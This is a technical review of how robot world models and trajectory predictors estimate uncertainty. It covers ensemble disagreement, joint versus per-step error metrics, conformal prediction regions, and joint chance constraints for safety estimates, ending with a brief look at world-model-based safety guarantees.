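Li, Krause and Hutter built the Robotic World Model, a learned simulator of a four-legged robot. Their follow-up, RWM-U, adds an ensemble of five predictors. A policy trains inside the simulator and loses reward when the predictors disagree, which should steer it away from situations where the model is unreliable. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested whether disagreement tracks the model's actual errors, using the released model and ten recorded walks of 20 seconds each.

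Disagreement ranked the errors well. Over the first 100 steps of a rollout (two seconds), its rank correlation with the total error was 0.90. A count of the steps taken would also correlate with the errors, because they grow during a rollout, but disagreement ranked them better than a step count at every horizon of 8 steps or more.

The disagreement was much too small to match the errors. If the errors were Gaussian and the disagreement gave the correct standard deviation, 68% of errors would be smaller than one predicted standard deviation. In the released model, 16% were that small at the first step and 4.6% over the first 100 steps. Reaching 68% would require multiplying the predicted standard deviation by 6.6 at one step, 31 over 100 steps and 42 over 368. Raising RWM-U's penalty weight could offset a constant factor, but no single weight can offset a factor that grows with the horizon.

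Much of the growth comes from how RWM-U runs its ensemble. After each step, it averages the five members' predictions and gives every member that average as its next input, so their disagreement never accumulates. In the example of the delivery robot with the worn wheel, members run this way would disagree by only 0.1 meters after 20 steps, instead of 2 meters. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, as in the TS∞ rule of PETS, coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%.

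The five predictors also share 89% of their parameters, so they tend to make the same mistakes. On walks left out of training, Singh's ensembles of this design reached 42% coverage when each member used its own predictions. Ensembles of three separately trained networks reached 48%.

Each predictor also outputs an estimate of the random noise. These estimates are low, which the RWM-U paper interprets as a sign that the environment has little randomness. Singh traced the low estimates to the training loss. The code draws a sample from the predicted Gaussian and takes its squared distance from the true value y. On average this equals (μ − y)² + σ², where μ and σ are the predicted mean and standard deviation, so shrinking σ toward zero lowers the loss however noisy the environment is.

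All these coverage figures are marginal, because Singh counted each variable at each step separately. Multiplying the spread by a different factor at each horizon brought the share of errors within one standard deviation close to 68% on the released model. But over 100 steps, only 84% of errors fell within two standard deviations, instead of 95%. Even a perfect set of factors would not show whether the model captures the dependence between steps.

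Singh did not train a policy, so nobody knows how the wrong spread affects a real robot's performance, and the recordings cover only one robot with one gait. The tests supported Brunzema and colleagues' findings about training. Over 368 steps, training on the model's own rollouts gave about a sixth of the error of teacher forcing and did better on all ten walks. Over a single step, it did slightly worse.

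### A joint model of errors over five steps

In *CondUQ*, Wang, Wang and Zhan (2026) jointly modeled a world model's errors at several steps. They used LeWorldModel, the deterministic JEPA, on Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block around a plane. Each five-step rollout gives five errors in the block's predicted angle, one per step.

A small network sorts the rollouts into 12 groups, using only the features that the world model predicts. It is trained to form groups whose errors are close to Gaussian. CondUQ checks whether the five errors are jointly Gaussian by testing random weighted sums of them, because a vector is jointly Gaussian if all its weighted sums are Gaussian. It then fits a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix to each group, using rollouts held out from training. This gives a joint error distribution for a prediction that otherwise has no uncertainty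 estimate.

LeWorldModel's errors at different steps were positively correlated and grew over the rollout. Some correlation would appear even if every step added an independent error, because each later error includes the earlier ones. If the added errors had equal variance, the correlation would be 0.45 between the total errors at steps 1 and 5, and 0.89 between those at steps 4 and 5. Positive correlations alone don't show that the model repeats the same mistake at every step.

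At the fifth step, the standard deviation was 6° in the easiest group and 99° in the hardest. Guessing the angle at random between −180° and 180° would give 104°, so by then the predictions in the hardest group contain little information. Each rollout stays in one group for all five steps, so CondUQ also captures that a hard rollout tends to be hard throughout, which a single Gaussian for all rollouts would miss.

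The errors still weren't Gaussian in the hardest group, which matters most for safety. Wang and colleagues judge the joint fit of the five errors from plots, not from a proper score. They also split each trajectory's rollouts between the training and held-out sets, so the held-out errors resemble the training errors more than errors from a new trajectory would. They leave situations unlike the collected data for future work.

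### Futures in which people collide

Researchers who forecast pedestrians' paths usually have a model generate 20 futures for a scene and compare them with what happened. The most common score is the minimum average displacement error, or ADE. To calculate it, they take each person's smallest error across the 20 futures and average these errors over everyone in the scene, so two people's smallest errors can come from different futures.

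Suppose two drivers approach a narrow gap, and a model generates only two futures, one in which both drivers go and one in which both wait. In reality, the left driver goes and the right driver waits. The first future matches the left driver exactly and the second matches the right driver exactly, so the ADE is zero. But the cars collide in the first future, and neither gets through in the second.

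Weng, Hoshino and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Metrics Matter*, argue for a joint version, JADE, that requires one future to be good for everyone:

ADE = (1/N) Σₙ minₖ eₖₙ,  JADE = minₖ (1/N) Σₙ eₖₙ,

where eₖₙ is the average distance between the predicted and actual paths of person n in future k, and N is the number of people. If going instead of waiting changes a car's position by 4 meters on average, each of the two futures is wrong by 4 meters for one car and right for the other. The JADE is then 2 meters.

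Weng and colleagues compared nine methods on five pedestrian scenes from the ETH and UCY datasets, using 20 futures of 4.8 seconds each.

| Method | ADE (m) | ADE rank | JADE (m) | JADE rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemoNet | 0.219 | 1 | 0.428 | 5 |
| AgentFormer | 0.233 | 2 | 0.384 | 2 |
| AgentFormer with joint loss | 0.245 | 3 | 0.357 | 1 |
| Y-Net | 0.257 | 4 | 0.475 | 8 |
| View Vertically | 0.267 | 5 | 0.408 | 4 |
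| View Vertically with joint loss | 0.292 | 6 | 0.392 | 3 |
| PECNet | 0.302 | 7 | 0.471 | 7 |
| Trajectron++ | 0.316 | 8 | 0.445 | 6 |
| S-GAN | 0.528 | 9 | 0.589 | 9 |

MemoNet fell from first place to fifth and Y-Net from fourth to eighth. Weng and colleagues made the two joint-loss versions by adding the joint error to the training objective. Both improved on JADE and got worse on ADE, so a developer choosing between models by ADE would have rejected them.

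JADE is often about twice as high as ADE. Weng and colleagues take this as evidence that ADE is too optimistic, but even a perfect model would show a gap. The densest scene has about 26 people at a time. Suppose each of them independently turned left or right with equal probability. Across 20 futures from a perfect model, every person would almost certainly turn the correct way at least once, but about 8 of the 26 would still turn the wrong way in the best single future. The changes in ranking are therefore better evidence of joint errors than the size of the gap.

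The evidence on collisions is less clear. Weng and colleagues count a collision when two predicted people come within 20 centimeters of each other. They report that the joint loss cut AgentFormer's mean collision rate from 6.3% to 5.4%. The rate for real pedestrians was 0.5%. But the paper gives two rates for each method, one for the best future and one averaged over all 20 predicted futures, and labels them inconsistently. The best future should have fewer collisions because it is closest to what the real people did. If so, the 6.3% and 5.4% are for the best future, and the joint loss raised the average over all 20 from 14.8% to 15.9%.

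A low collision rate isn't enough either. S-GAN did worst on both error measures but had fewer collisions than at least six of the other eight methods, under either reading of the labels.

Joint errors come from research on vehicles. Waymo, a self-driving car company, reports them in its motion prediction challenge, but few papers reported them when Weng and colleagues wrote theirs.

### Why the best of 20 futures is a poor test

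ADE and JADE both ignore all but the best futures, so a model can score well with the wrong probabilities. Shahroudi, Lepson and Kull (2024), in *Evaluation of Trajectory Distribution Predictions with Energy Score*, prove that such scores are improper. Their yes/no case applies directly to a car that may fail to stop. Let p be the true probability that it fails and q the probability in the forecast. A model generates K independent futures, and the error is 0 if at least one of them is right and 1 if none is. The expected error is

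p(1 − q)ᴷ + (1 − p)qᴷ,

and for K of at least 2 it is lowest when

q/(1 − q) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/(K − 1)).

With two futures, the forecast that scores best is the true probability. With 20 futures and a true probability of 10%, it is 47%, and with more futures it approaches 50%. Tuning a model on this score would therefore teach it to give a rare failure a probability close to 50%.

Weng and colleagues take the minimum because a recording shows only one of the futures that could have happened, so a score that averages over all the predicted ones penalizes plausible futures that didn't occur. This is true for any single scene, but over many scenes a proper score doesn't penalize a model for including plausible alternatives at their true frequency.

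Shahroudi and colleagues propose the energy score instead. They compared two ways of drawing 20 futures from the same pedestrian model, SGCN. One spreads its random draws evenly, and the other uses a network, NPSN, trained to pick the futures. NPSN did better on minimum ADE in all five scenes, averaging 0.21 meters against 0.29. This advantage disappeared on the energy score, which also depends on how the futures are distributed. The two methods tied at 0.76 on average, and the evenly spread draws did better in three scenes, though by only 0.01 to 0.03.

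The result also depends on whether the evaluator applies the energy score to each moment or to the whole path. Suppose two forecasts both say that, at each of two moments, a pedestrian is equally likely to be on the left or the right of a walkway, and the two positions are one meter apart. In the first forecast the pedestrian stays on one side, and in the second the pedestrian switches sides. If the real pedestrian stays on one side, averaging the energy score over the two moments gives 0.25 for both forecasts. Applying it to the whole path gives 0.35 for the first and 0.65 for the second.

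Shahroudi and colleagues use a similar pair of forecasts to recommend computing both versions, because comparing them helps locate an error. But they score each pedestrian separately, so their results don't show whether the predicted pedestrians would collide. Testing that would require applying the score jointly to the paths of everyone in the scene.

### When the planner leaves the logged data

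A score on logged data gives the most weight to situations that were common in the log, but a planner's choices may lead to quite different ones. Suppose a model wrongly treats two drivers as independent, which lowers its joint log score by 1 nat at narrow gaps and has no effect elsewhere. If narrow gaps make up 2% of the log, the average score drops by 0.02 nats, which an evaluator could easily miss. If the planner usually picks a route that leads through narrow gaps half of the time, the average drop on its own trips is 0.5 nats.

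In *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) measured this effect with conformal prediction, which uses a model's past errors to draw a region around each new prediction. The evaluator collects the model's errors on calibration data and sets the region's radius to the value that 90% of them don't exceed. If new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration data, the regions contain at least 90% of outcomes on average, for any model.

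The guarantee fails when the actions change. Suppose a robot moved slowly in 90% of the recorded steps, with prediction errors below 10 centimeters, and quickly in the other 10%, with errors between 10 and 30 centimeters. A 10-centimeter radius therefore covers 90% of the recorded outcomes. If a new planner moves quickly half of the time, regions of that radius will contain only 50% of outcomes.

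Weighting the calibration data fixes this. Each recorded step gets the weight

w(s, a) = (how often the planner reaches s ÷ how often s occurs in the log) × (how often the planner takes a in s ÷ how often the log does).

If both speeds occur in the same states, the quick steps get a weight of 5 and the slow ones about 0.56, so each kind makes up half the total weight. The 90% radius becomes 26 centimeters, which restores the coverage without changing the model.

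Mittal and Gupta tested the method on a world model that predicts the features of the next camera image, using 192 recorded transitions of a real robot arm. They made small movements more common in the calibration data and large movements more common in the test data. The model made larger errors on large movements. The table gives the share of outcomes that fell inside regions meant to contain 90% of them.

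| Strength of the shift | Without weights | With learned weights | Effective number of calibration cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 90.3% | 500 |
| Weak | 81.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| Medium | 69.0% | 91.8% | 175 |
| Strong | 55.0% | 90.9% | 73 |

Mittal and Gupta learned the weights by training a classifier to tell planned steps from logged ones. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and gives a step probability h of being planned, the step's weight is h/(1 − h). The classifier doesn't use outcomes, so a developer could compute the weights from proposed plans before the robot carries any out.

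The last column shows the drawback of weighting. Under the strong shift, the weights range from about 0.05 to 20, and a few heavily weighted cases largely determine the result. Capping the weights at 5 raised the effective number of cases from 73 to 125 but lowered coverage to 83.8%, because the weighted data no longer matched the test data.

The experiment tests the weighting cleanly but is only a weak test of planning, because Mittal and Gupta drew the calibration and test cases from the same 192 transitions and created the shift with a formula instead of running a planner. The weights also work only if the planner's states and actions occur in the log and have the same consequences there. For example, if other drivers learn that the robot always gives way and start to behave differently, reweighting old recordings won't help.

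The results also don't test joint predictions over time, because each region covers only one step. Even within a step, the error combines all the image features into a single distance, so good coverage doesn't show that the model captures how the features vary together. The guarantee is "marginal", meaning that it averages over situations, so coverage can be too low in dangerous ones and too high in others.

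Extending the weights to whole trajectories is difficult because a trajectory's weight is the product of the action ratios at every step. In the weak shift, the effective number of cases falls by 27%, from 500 to 366. If each further step reduced it by the same proportion, 500 recorded trajectories would be equivalent to about 22 after 10 steps and one after 20. Conformal regions for whole trajectories exist, but they have the same problem when a planner changes the actions.

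### Plans that look good because the model is wrong

A planner also searches for plans with high predicted rewards, and a plan's predicted reward can be high because the model is wrong about it. Suppose many plans are equally good, and the model's estimate of each plan's reward has a Gaussian error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but the planner chooses the plan with the highest estimate, and that estimate is too high on average. The table shows by how much.

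| Number of plans | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

Errors shared across plans do less harm because they raise or lower all the estimates together, so the planner still chooses the same plan. How much a planner overestimates the value of its chosen plan therefore depends on the joint distribution of the model's errors across plans. Measuring that distribution requires a simulator or repeated trials, because a log usually contains the outcome of only one plan per situation.

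Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, studied planners that use video world models. In one simulated task, a robot pushed a block toward a target. The training data mostly contained a default action, and the researchers varied how often other actions appeared. They measured regret on a scale where the best available action scores 0 and a random one scores 1.

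When 5% of the training clips showed other actions, considering 128 candidate plans instead of 16 lowered the standard model's regret from 0.45 to 0.30. When only 0.5% of the clips showed them, going beyond 16 candidates didn't help, and regret went from 0.75 to 0.77. Averaging more rollouts per plan didn't help either, because it removes sampling noise but not the model's errors about actions that were rare in its training data.

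Realistic videos did not reliably lead to good decisions. Within any one model, regret was almost unrelated to peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the predicted video with the real one pixel by pixel (the rank correlation was about −0.03). The 22% of decisions with the best videos by this measure had a higher average regret (0.49) than the rest (0.26). Most pixels show the table and the background, so a video can match the real one closely and still show the block in the wrong place.

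Kim and colleagues propose a different check as part of a method called CURE. For each fixed action b, it computes

certificate = predicted gain over b − ε × ‖α_b − α_π‖,

where ε is the model's typical error in comparing actions, measured on held-out data. Each α is the probability that a rule takes an action divided by the action's frequency in the training data, for the rule "always take b" and for the planner π. If the certificate is positive for every b, no fixed action should beat the planner.

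The last factor is large when the planner relies on rare actions. With one default action and one alternative, the factor is about 2.3 if the alternative makes up 25% of the data and about 14 if it makes up 0.5%. For a typical error of 0.05, the required predicted gain is then 0.12 in the first case and 0.71 in the second.

In the block-pushing task, the certificate applied a version of the formula to one scene at a time and accepted 22% of the decisions. The accepted decisions had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. Where the certificate fails for lack of data, CURE collects new recordings of the missing actions. When the other actions were rarest, collecting 300 new clips this way cut regret from 0.73 to 0.29. Collecting clips where the model was most uncertain cut it only to 0.38, which fits the concern that models can be confident about actions they know little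 about.

CURE tests whether the planner gets the average reward right. It scores each complete rollout with one number, which can reflect a collision between two cars if the reward accounts for it. But two models with the same average rewards get the same certificate, even if one badly underestimates the chance of a rare disaster that the reward barely penalizes.

Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Uncertainty from Frozen World Models for Visual Planning*, tested uncertainty estimates on the planner's own candidate plans for a simulated robot that has to lift a block. An added network uses a world model's single prediction to estimate where each of several points on the block and the arm will really end up. The planner samples 300 candidate plans, keeps the best 30, samples new ones around them and repeats this ten times. In the first round, regions meant to contain a point's true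 position 90% of the time did so 89–92% of the time from the front camera and 83–89% from the side camera. Coverage stayed in these ranges throughout the search, so here the marginal uncertainty estimates remained largely reliable as the planner selected among plans.

Lifting the block requires all the points to be in the right place together, which is a joint event. Yin and colleagues show that their planner rarely needed the dependence between points to compare two plans. They score each point by how close it is to its goal and rate a plan by the expected geometric mean of the scores. Suppose two points each have a 50% chance of scoring 1 and otherwise score ¼. The plan's value is 0.625 if the points always succeed together, 0.56 if they are independent and 0.5 if exactly one always succeeds. The marginals alone limit the value to between 0.5 and 0.625, so a plan whose marginals give a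 range of 0.7 to 0.8 is better whatever the dependence. In the lifting task, these ranges were enough to rank 96% of all pairs of plans.

That result depends on a goal that gives partial credit for getting one point in place. If the robot needed both, the same marginals would allow any chance of success from 0% to 50%.

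## What does a wrong joint distribution do to a safety estimate?

Most safety requirements are all-or-nothing. A robot has to avoid a collision at every step of a trip, and a backup only helps if it works when the main system has failed. Suppose a plan has 50 steps with a 1% chance of failure at each, and the robot has two safeguards, its normal brakes and an emergency stop, which each fail 1% of the time. These marginals are consistent with very different overall risks.

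| How the failures relate | At least one of the 50 steps fails | Both safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 50% | 0% |
| They are independent | 39.5% | 0.01% |
| They always coincide | 1% | 1% |

If failures tend to coincide, assuming they are independent overstates the risk that something goes wrong during the trip by a factor of up to 40, and understates the risk that both safeguards fail by a factor of up to 100.

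Even a rare shared cause can make it much more likely that both safeguards fail together. Suppose the robot's battery voltage drops on 2% of trips, and each safeguard fails on half of those trips, independently of the other, and never otherwise. Each safeguard still fails on 1% of trips, but both fail on 2% × ½ × ½ = 0.5% of trips, which is 50 times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent across all trips.

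The Fréchet bounds give the general limits. For events with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ,

max(pᵢ) ≤ P(at least one happens) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ),

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all happen) ≤ min(pᵢ).

Some joint distribution attains each limit, so tightening them requires some knowledge of the dependence. The upper limit in the first line is Boole's inequality, also called the union bound. *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) uses corresponding bounds for copulas.

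### Limiting risk per step or per trip

A chance constraint requires a plan to keep the probability of a bad event below a stated limit. Developers can apply the limit to each step separately or to the whole trip. Lew, Bonalli and Pavone (2023) point out in *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* that limiting the risk at each step doesn't limit the risk over the whole trip. If each of 50 steps has a 5% chance of collision and the steps are independent, the robot collides on 92% of trips.

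A joint chance constraint limits the risk for the whole trip. Checking it exactly requires integrating over the robot's positions at all steps together. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) notes that this is generally possible only in low dimensions. Engineers therefore often divide the permitted risk among the steps. If the limit for the trip is 5%, each of 50 steps may get 0.1%, and Boole's inequality guarantees that the total risk stays within 5%, however the outcomes at different steps depend on each other.

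The shares don't have to be equal. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) treats risk as a limited resource and looks for the division that minimizes the plan's objective function, an idea it credits to Ono and Williams (2008). A robot crossing one busy lane and one empty lane would assign most of its risk budget to the busy one. The method is still used in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026), where the controller adjusts the division while it runs.

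How much caution this adds depends on how failures at different steps are related. If they are independent, the total risk is 4.9%, so the split adds almost no unnecessary caution. If they always coincide, the total risk is only 0.1%, 50 times lower than it needs to be, and the robot stays farther from obstacles than necessary. When position errors are Gaussian, a risk of 0.1% requires a margin of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with 1.6 for a risk of 5%. The larger margin may lengthen the path slightly, or it may rule out the only gap the robot could have used.

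Solving the joint constraint directly removes this caution but can produce odd behavior. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) tracks whether a simulated vehicle has already entered a restricted area. Once it has, the trip counts as a failure whatever happens next, so the best policy no longer limits risk and drives straight through it. Under Boole's version, every further step inside the area adds to the risk, which favors leaving. A developer who cares how bad a failure gets has to include severity in the objective.

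### Why adding up step risks goes wrong

A moving robot's position changes little between two nearby moments, so a collision at one usually means a collision at the other. In *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015) measured how much this correlation matters for a simulated robot on a path with about 100 waypoints.

| Method | Estimated chance of collision |
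|---|---|
| Simulating complete paths | 1.0% |
| Adding the risks at all waypoints | 22.7% |
| Treating the waypoints as independent | 20.4% |
| Using each waypoint's risk given no collision at the previous one | 2.0% |

Adding waypoints makes the sum and the independence estimate worse. Under Gaussian noise, every waypoint has some risk, so with enough waypoints the sum exceeds 100% and the independence estimate approaches 100%, whatever the true risk is. With too few waypoints, the planner misses collisions between them, and Boole's inequality bounds the risk only at the moments the planner checks. For these reasons, *Real-Time Stochastic Kinodynamic Motion Planning via Multiobjective Search on GPUs* (2016) warns that neither method is certain to overestimate or underestimate the true risk.

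Even a little information about dependence tightens the bound considerably. In the earlier plan, each of the 50 steps has a 1% risk of failure. If nine out of ten failures at each later step continue from the step before, the chance that a new failure begins there is only 0.1%. The total risk is then at most 1% for the first step plus 49 × 0.1% for the rest, or 5.9% instead of 50%. The last method in the table uses the same kind of information. Janson and colleagues explain that it approximates the conditional distributions as Gaussians, so it can be wrong by a factor of several and may underestimate the risk.

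Simulating complete paths and counting collisions automatically accounts for the dependence, but rare collisions require many simulations. If the true risk is p, the relative error of an estimate from m rollouts is about 1/√(mp). For a plan with a 1% risk, 1,000 rollouts produce about ten collisions, and the estimated risk is typically off by about a third. Janson and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of simulations. They push the simulated noise toward obstacles to make collisions common, then weight each path by its original likelihood divided by its likelihood with the push, so that paths the push made more common count for less. Their planner needed about 2,000 simulated paths for a complete search. Without importance sampling, a single estimate accurate to a tenth of a percentage point would take almost 40,000.

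Lew and colleagues also plan with complete sampled trajectories. They draw unknown constants, such as the mass of a drone's payload, once at the start of each trajectory, so the same values apply at every step. They limit the average value at risk, here the average of the worst 5% of trajectories. If a planner simulates 1,000 trajectories and records how far the robot gets into an obstacle on each (negative if it stays clear), the 50 worst values must average zero or less. The chance of a collision among the samples is then at most 5%, because with more than 50 collisions, the 50 worst values would all be positive and so would their average. The limit also accounts for how deep the robot gets into the obstacle, which a chance constraint ignores.

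All these estimates depend on the rollouts having the right joint distribution. For the robot with the worn wheel, redrawing the ensemble member at every step cut the estimated chance of passing the wall from 16% to 0.08%. A planner with a 1% limit would then accept the plan. Running more rollouts would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

### Rare events that happen together

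A model can have the right marginals and correlation and still give a badly wrong probability of joint extremes. Take two models of two cars' speeds, each with normal marginals and a correlation of 0.5. One is jointly Gaussian. In the other, the cars drive in a convoy half of the time, which puts them at the same percentile of their speed distributions, and their speeds are independent the rest of the time. The table gives the chance that the second car is extremely fast when the first one is.

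| "Extremely fast" means the fastest | Gaussian model | Convoy model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 55% |
| 1% | 13% | 50.5% |
| 0.01% | 2.3% | 50.0% |

As the extremes get rarer, this chance approaches a limit that statisticians call the coefficient of tail dependence. It is 0.5 for the convoy model and zero for every Gaussian distribution with a correlation below 1. The bivariate t distribution resembles a Gaussian with heavier tails, and its coefficient is 0.31 with three degrees of freedom and the same correlation of 0.5.

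If the robot can't avoid a crash when both cars are in their fastest 0.01%, the Gaussian model puts that risk at about 1 in 430,000 and the convoy model at 1 in 20,000. Both models get the same Dawid–Sebastiani score because it depends only on means and covariances, which are the same for both. Counting joint extremes works only when they are common enough to appear in the data. Among 1,000 test cases, the first car is in its fastest 1% about ten times, and the second car is also in its fastest 1% in about one of those cases under the Gaussian model and five under the convoy model. Neither car is likely to reach its fastest 0.01%. At that level the estimate comes from the mathematical form of the model, and a developer who chooses a Gaussian is assuming that extremes rarely coincide.

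### Regions that cover a whole trajectory

Conformal prediction can limit joint risk without relying on a model's probabilities, since it uses only the model's past errors. In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) use it to steer a simulated robot among pedestrians. At each of T steps, they draw a circle around a pedestrian's predicted position, large enough to contain the true position with probability 1 − δ/T. By Boole's inequality, the true positions at all T steps fall inside their circles with probability at least 1 − δ, and the controller keeps the robot out of every circle. For several pedestrians, they size the circles using the largest error among them, so they need no assumption about how the pedestrians' errors are related.

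With δ = 5% and 20 steps, each circle has to contain the position at its step 99.75% of the time. The complete set of circles contained 498 of 500 test paths (99.6%), well above the 95% target. A finite radius at the 99.75% level requires at least 399 calibration recordings, and a 1% risk over 50 steps raises the minimum to 4,999.

Replanning at every step with updated circles made the robot less cautious and cut its average cost from 414 to 367. In a second test, a simulated car drove through an intersection with four pedestrians and broke the safety constraint in one of 100 runs. That is a good result, but the theorem doesn't strictly cover it. Lindemann and colleagues had too few recordings to set the circles for the full 60 steps, so they set them for 30. By Boole's inequality, this limits the risk over 60 steps to 10% instead of 5%. They also used the smallest of several similar radii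 and let the controller relax the constraint when it found no solution.

Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, avoid Boole's inequality by giving each recorded path a single score,

R = max(α₁R₁, …, α_T R_T),

where Rₜ is the prediction error at step t and αₜ is a weight. If 95% of paths have a score of at most C, then a circle of radius C/αₜ at every step covers the whole path 95% of the time. A path with large errors at ten steps now counts as one failure, not ten. Without the weights, the last steps would determine the score, because errors grow with time, and the circles for the early steps would be far too large. An optimization on a separate set of recordings chooses the weights.

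Averaged over 100 random splits of a pedestrian dataset, this method covered 95.6% of paths and the Boole version covered 99.5%, with a target of 95% for both. The new circles were much smaller. How much a planner gains depends on how strongly the errors coincide. If 20 errors are independent, each circle must hold about 99.74% of the time, so the circles can barely shrink. If the errors coincide perfectly, 95% is enough for each circle, which halves its area when the errors are Gaussian in the plane. The reduction is even larger when errors have long tails. Cleaveland and colleagues suggest this is why their method helped more with pedestrians than with a fighter jet's altitude.

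Sun and Yu (2022), in *Copula Conformal Prediction for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, explicitly estimate the dependence between errors at different steps. They use half of the calibration data to estimate the distribution of errors at each step, and the other half to estimate the copula of the errors, which gives how often a set of percentiles, one per step, covers all the steps together. They then search for the lowest percentiles that cover the target share of complete paths. The paper reports results for three-second forecasts of vehicle paths with a target of 90%.

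| Method | Paths covered | Average area |
|---|---|---|
| Boole's inequality | 98.8% | 397 |
| Copula, one calibration set | 89.7% | 107 |
| Copula, two calibration sets | 90.2% | 127 |

The second calibration set makes the regions slightly larger but gives a guarantee that the single-set version lacks. It also needs data, and when Sun and Yu forecast COVID-19 cases with only 100 calibration series, coverage fell below 90% in one of three runs.

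Some planners, such as the one in *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024), set a region for each look-ahead step without correcting for the number of steps. If each region holds 95% of the time, the upper bound from Boole's inequality on the chance of a miss over 20 steps is 100%, which is uninformative.

Safety estimates based on confidence regions are cautious even if the regions' joint coverage is exact, because they count every outcome outside the region as a failure. For example, a pedestrian who leaves a circular region on the side away from the robot is no danger to it. *An analytical safe approximation to joint chance-constrained programming with additive Gaussian noises* (2019) reports that fitting a whole confidence region inside the safe set is generally more cautious than using Boole's inequality to split the risk among the constraints.

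The guarantees also hold only under certain conditions. Lindemann and colleagues assume that the robot's actions don't change how pedestrians move. The same assumption fails for drivers, who brake when a robot steps out. Coverage can also fail under a new planner, as it did in the tests on a robot arm. Even when the guarantees hold, the 5% of paths they don't cover could all occur on icy days.

### Better-calibrated predictions in a planner

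Another approach is to improve the predicted probabilities during training. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell, 2026) tested whether this leads to safer plans. Its predictors output a two-dimensional Gaussian for each pedestrian at each step. If these forecasts are right, 39% of true positions fall within one standard deviation, 86% within two and 99% within three. The training loss penalizes both departures from this pattern and errors in the predicted mean.

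The researchers trained four predictors with the usual log score and again with the new loss, then used each to steer a robot through recorded crowds in four places. The new loss improved calibration in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The robot reached its goal more often in 10 of them, less often in 5 and equally often in 1, and the average collision rate fell from 15.3% to 12.6%. The robot usually took longer with the new loss because it waited or made detours.

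Calibration and safety were only loosely related. In the scene outside a hotel, calibration improved for all four predictors, but success fell for three of them. Some differences are tiny. With 44 test scenarios in one scene, a drop from 95% to 93% is a difference of one run.

These tests concern only marginals. The loss treats each pedestrian's position at each step separately, so it doesn't penalize a model for missing that an error will persist or that two pedestrians will swerve together. The planner's safety limit also applies separately, allowing up to a 20% collision probability for each pedestrian at each step, which over 12 steps puts no limit on the total collision probability. The study is therefore evidence that better marginals often help a planner, but it can't show how much a correct joint distribution would improve safety.

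### Planning for the worst

A planner that has only the marginals can plan for the worst dependence consistent with them. If the goal is that no step fails, splitting a risk budget by Boole's inequality does this. For other goals, the worst case may be different. Suppose each of two legs of a delivery has a 5% chance of a ten-minute delay. A robot with five minutes to spare is late if either leg is delayed, so the worst case is that the delays never occur on the same trip, which makes it late 10% of the time. With 15 minutes to spare, it is late only if both legs are delayed, and the worst case is 5%, when the delays always occur together. The planner therefore has to find the worst dependence separately for each goal and sometimes for each plan.

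The main drawback of assuming the worst case is that backups look worthless. Two safeguards that each fail 1% of the time would always fail together, so the risk with both would be 1%, the same as with one. A planner that always made this assumption would never add a second safeguard.

Engineers can avoid this problem by testing the safeguards together. If the emergency stop works in at least 90% of brake failures, the chance that both fail is at most 0.1%. Engineers could establish this with 95% confidence from 29 brake failures in which the emergency stop worked every time. But the failures have to be realistic. If engineers disconnect the brakes by hand while the battery is full, the test misses the shared cause that would disable both safeguards.

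When the uncertainty is about the model itself, developers often penalize disagreement within an ensemble. The planner maximizes

predicted reward − λ × disagreement,

summed over the steps, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the penalty is always at least as large as the model's error, the robot will do at least as well as the adjusted total predicts. The walking robot's ensemble, which Singh tested, would not meet this condition without a much larger λ for long rollouts than for short ones. If all the members have learned the same mistake, there is no disagreement to penalize.

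Adding up the penalty step by step also ignores dependence between steps. Suppose one robot has a worn wheel and another crosses 20 uneven paving slabs that each push it sideways by an independent, unknown amount. The ensemble members disagree by 0.1 meters at each step for both robots, so both plans get the same penalty. After 20 steps, the members disagree about the final position by 2 meters for the worn wheel but only 0.45 meters for the slabs. A planner can detect this difference by running each member through the complete plan and comparing the final positions or the predicted chances of a crash.

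This kind of pessimism also keeps the robot from trying unfamiliar actions and collecting the data that would correct the model. EpicWorldModel's planner instead rewards actions with uncertain outcomes. Developers can reward uncertainty while the robot is learning in a safe place and penalize it once the robot is on the road.

### Can a world model support a safety guarantee?

Some researchers want to go further and prove that an AI system's plans are safe. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI", which combines a world model, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks plans against both. The verifier might approve a plan only if there is a proof that the chance of harm, according to the world model, is below a stated limit.

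The case for using a world model to prove safety is strongest where real trials are too few or too dangerous. To show with 95% confidence that a robot crashes on fewer than one trip in a million, its developers would need about three million trips without a crash, and they would have to start again after changing the planner. With a world model, they can examine combinations of events that have never occurred, and the proof has explicit assumptions that others can challenge. A simulated crash is useful even if the model is imperfect, because it gives engineers a specific plan to investigate. Some proofs also depend very little on the model. For example, if the robot waits until both cars have passed, its safety doesn't depend on how their braking failures are related.

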